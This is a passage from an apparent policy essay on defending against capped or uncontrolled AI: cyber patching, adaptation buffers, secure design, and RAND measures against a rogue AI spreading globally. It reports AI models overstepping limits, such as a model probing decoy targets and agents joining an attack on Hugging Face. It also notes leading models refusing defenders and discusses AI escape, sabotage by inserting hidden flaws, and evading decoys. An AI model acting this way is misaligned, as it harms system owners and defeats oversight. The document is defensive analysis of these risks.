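The lead could be very large. In the earlier example, a laboratory had 100,000 times as many chips as a holder with one server. If the holder's software is seven months behind and efficiency triples every year, the laboratory gets 1.9 times as much work from each chip, so its AIs can do about 190,000 times as much work in total. Nearly all of that advantage comes from the chips, so the defenders would keep it even if a cap stopped their AIs at human level.

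But greater numbers may not make up for lower intelligence. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who chose their moves by vote. Both sides in chess start with the same pieces, but real defenders would also have the police, the money and most of the world's computers. These advantages should be enough against a copy at human level. No one knows how long they would last against a copy that kept improving.

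### Adaptation buffers

Defenders can also use the time before a dangerous ability spreads. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner criticises the plan by Hendrycks and colleagues to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists indefinitely. She argues that the most advanced models always need huge clusters, but a fixed capability, such as being able to help a novice hack the American power grid, gets cheaper every year. Controls on it therefore have to become more intrusive while achieving less. Human-level AI under a cap is a fixed capability in this sense.

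Toner calls the time between a model first gaining an ability and that ability becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer". During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For cyberattacks, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building new AI abilities into common security software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. Governments could lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases or by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier.

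Open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, which gives defenders that long to prepare for cyber attacks. Those who get early access have longer. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations on 7 April 2026 instead of releasing it to the public. In June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* predicted that many other developers would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. If so, the first organisations had 8 to 14 months to prepare, and the roughly 150 that joined in June had 6 to 12. An organisation without early access has no time to prepare if an open-weight model arrives before the closed one goes on sale.

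Toner's argument is about people who misuse AI. She says it does not cover an AI that escapes human control, because people have long experience adapting to dangerous tools but none dealing with machines smarter than themselves. She is also pessimistic about a world where several new threats arrive within a few years. A seed could both escape human control and create several new threats in that short a time.

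### Early access for defenders

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing its Mythos Preview model, shows what defenders can do with a head start. Anthropic judged the model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, so it gave access to companies that maintain widely used software, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and some 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about a month.

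OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that with the right tools the model can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches 'Critical' Cybersecurity Level* reports that OpenAI planned to offer its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first, then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It had already given vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Many defenders had found that leading models often refused to help them, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

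Repairing a single flaw takes about two months, much less time than the buffer allows. Anthropic found that developers needed two weeks on average to write a patch for a serious flaw. By convention, whoever finds the flaw then waits about 45 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the patch.

The difficulty is that there are more flaws than developers can quickly fix. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the developers of open-source software, and the developers had patched 75. Some developers, many of them volunteers, asked the company to slow down. By 9 November, Anthropic had recorded 37,966 findings and marked 217 as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). In May, Anthropic expected its existing findings to include nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source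 software. At the current rate of about 31 fixes a month, those would take more than ten years to fix.

The real fix rate is probably higher, because some developers fix flaws without announcing it. Some findings also turn out not to matter. The developers of curl, a common program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. But the backlog is growing. VulnCheck has counted nearly 12,000 new findings since September and only 15 new fixes.

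Companies can repair their own code much faster. Customers of an Anthropic security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, a rate that would clear 3,900 in under six weeks. Microsoft has fixed more than 5,100 flaws in 2026, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Defenders of open-source software therefore need more people, or trustworthy AIs, to check and repair the flaws that others find. OpenAI's *Daybreak* likewise argues that reporting flaws does not by itself protect anyone.

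A patch protects only the people who install it, and it shows attackers where the flaw was. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google has found at least one operation that turns new patches into working attacks without human help. When attackers began using a flaw in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers, the US government gave its agencies three days to install the fix. Defenders may therefore have only days to install a patch, even if they had months to find the flaw.

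Defenders need to decide which flaws to repair first. Of roughly 95,000 flaws registered in 2026, only about 200 are on the American government's list of those that attackers are known to have used. That makes prioritising easier for now, though attackers could use many more if human-level AIs did the work for them. To prevent runaway growth, the most urgent repairs are to systems that could give someone holding a copy of the AI more computing power, such as data centres, cloud accounts and payment systems, and to the servers that store model weights.

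### Decentralised security

When one flaw is patched, attackers can look for another. Peterson and colleagues would prefer computers that are secure by design, and say that most of the necessary methods have existed since the 1960s and 1970s. In capability-based security, for example, a program can use only the files and devices it has explicit permission to use, so an attacker who takes over one program gains little else. There is also a mathematical proof that seL4, an operating system core, is secure.

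To the extent that such a proof holds, the attacker's intelligence does not matter, which would be very valuable against an AI that had passed human level. But the proof for seL4 assumes that the hardware works as designed, and no proof can stop an attacker from talking an employee into giving away a password.

Peterson and colleagues also want advanced AI to belong to many owners with different goals, so that no single AI can dominate. They think one AI in charge of the world would be a benevolent dictator at best. They compare spreading ownership to a constitution that divides power between institutions. In their view, companies and states are already far more capable than any individual, and civilisation has mostly kept them in check.

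They accept that one AI suddenly pulling ahead is more likely, and more dangerous, than gradual growth. They answer that developers who can control the first such AI well enough to give it good goals can instead use the breakthrough to create many AIs for many owners. This does not help if the holder of that first AI does not want to share it, or if nobody can control it.

It has also been hard to persuade people to adopt secure design. Peterson and colleagues thought that adding even 3 per cent to costs would make wide adoption very unlikely, and that after a major attack people would put more effort into familiar methods that do not work. The large number of patches released in 2026 largely fits that prediction. But human-level AIs could make it much cheaper to rewrite old software, and Anthropic already recommends using models like Mythos Preview to rebuild old programs in safer programming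 languages.

### When attack is cheaper than defence

A defender has to fix every flaw, because an attacker may need only one. Suppose a new model could find 20 flaws in a company's network, and the company has a 90 per cent chance of fixing each one in time. The chance that it fixes all 20 is only 12 per cent. If its chance of fixing each flaw were 99 per cent, the chance of fixing them all would be 82 per cent.

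Defenders have an advantage once the attacker is inside, because a serious attack takes many steps. AISI's simulated attack had 32. If each step had a 5 per cent chance of exposing the intruder, the intruder would complete all 32 unnoticed only 19 per cent of the time. Attackers and defenders may also tend to find the same flaws. The developers of OpenSSH have several times seen AI tools find a flaw that another researcher later found independently. If this is common, each repair removes a flaw that an attacker would probably have found.

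Pathogens are harder to defend against. A software company can send a patch to every customer within hours, but a new vaccine needs trials and factories. People began receiving authorised Covid-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast. Even if the buffer were that long, nobody could start work on a vaccine against a pathogen that an attacker had not yet designed.

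For biology, Toner therefore suggests measures that work against many diseases, such as stockpiling protective equipment, improving disease detection, and developing antiviral drugs that act on many viruses. She also suggests that companies screen DNA orders. These measures would save lives, but might not contain a pathogen designed to spread quickly. Developers could also filter biology out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, to make a leaked copy less useful for making a weapon.

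### Whether defenders can trust their own AIs

AIs strong enough to protect the world's computers could also attack them. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that OpenAI adapted for vetted defenders, tried to access decoy targets 56 per cent of the time in tests without its usual safeguards. Astra reportedly stayed within its assigned task, but this is limited evidence of how it would behave elsewhere, because a capable AI might recognise a decoy.

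Spreading the work among many AIs helps only if they don't all fail together. Copies of one model are a poor check on each other. For example, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. AIs from different companies might also share faults if they learned from the same data, or if one company distilled its model from another's.

Defenders can reduce this risk by using AI for work whose results they can check. If an AI writes a proof that a program is secure, an ordinary computer can verify the proof even if the AI is untrustworthy, though people still have to check that it covers the right property. Most patches come without a proof, so an untrustworthy AI could fix one flaw and secretly add another. Help Net Security reports that Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, now lets some customers install patches written by AI agents before its engineers have finished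 reviewing them. This saves time, but those customers rely on the AI more than they would after a full review.

### Keeping a lead under a cap

Defenders who rely on a lead in capability have to keep developing more capable AI, which a cap is meant to stop. Without a cap, each generation of models gives them a new buffer before private copies catch up, but also new dangers to prepare for. A cap would hold their AIs at human level, and private copies would catch up within about a year if open-weight models keep their present pace.

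The cap gives defenders one advantage, which is a fixed threat to prepare for. They can keep repairing until they catch up, instead of starting again with each new model. But if a holder's AI passes the cap, it will have abilities that nobody has tested defences against, and there will be no buffer.

A government could respond by setting two limits on AI, human level for the public and slightly higher for a few guarded laboratories that test defences. The restricted releases of Mythos Preview and Astra worked this way for a few months. Under a cap, the arrangement would have to be permanent, and it would carry the same risks of theft and foreign attack as an AI nanny. Peterson and colleagues describe a similar problem with defences against advanced nanotechnology, where each side may strike first for fear that the other will, and they see no simple answer.

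*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than on winning or slowing the race to advanced AI. Secure software, spare equipment and recovery plans are useful with or without a cap, and defenders can work on them without stronger AI. But defenders cannot learn from these preparations what the next AI will be able to do.

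### If a copy begins to spread

Officials can switch off an AI that they find running on one server. In a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers a much worse case, in which an uncontrolled AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and threatens a catastrophe. He looks at three measures that the United States might be able to take quickly, alone and with worldwide effect.

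The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A windowless building with metal walls would reduce the pulse tenfold, so data centres might survive while the public lost electricity. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

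Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage but might not stop the AI. Vermeer examines three ways to do it:

- **Routing.** The largest networks could stop announcing the routes that data should take, but many of these networks are outside the United States.
- **Addresses.** Twelve organisations run the root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. If all twelve shut their servers down, most lookups would probably fail after a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
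- **Physical connections.** Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables could disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private cables would still carry some.

None of these would remove the AI from computers it had already reached, and people would have to hunt for it without the internet. Someone could also keep the weights on a portable drive and start again after the shutdown.

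The third measure is to use other AI tools against the uncontrolled AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would spread and use up the computing power the AI needs, and "hunter/killer" AIs that would find and delete it. The hunters could have whole data centres to themselves, while the uncontrolled AI might have to steal its computing power. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other two measures, but nobody has shown that they would. To succeed, a hunter might need so much independence that people could no longer control it.

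Vermeer concludes that none of these measures is likely to be reliable, so preventing the crisis is essential. He also recommends that governments plan in advance with other countries and organisations, because this would allow faster local responses with less damage. RAND has begun to rehearse such decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants, acting as senior American security officials, had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyber attack by uncontrolled AIs.
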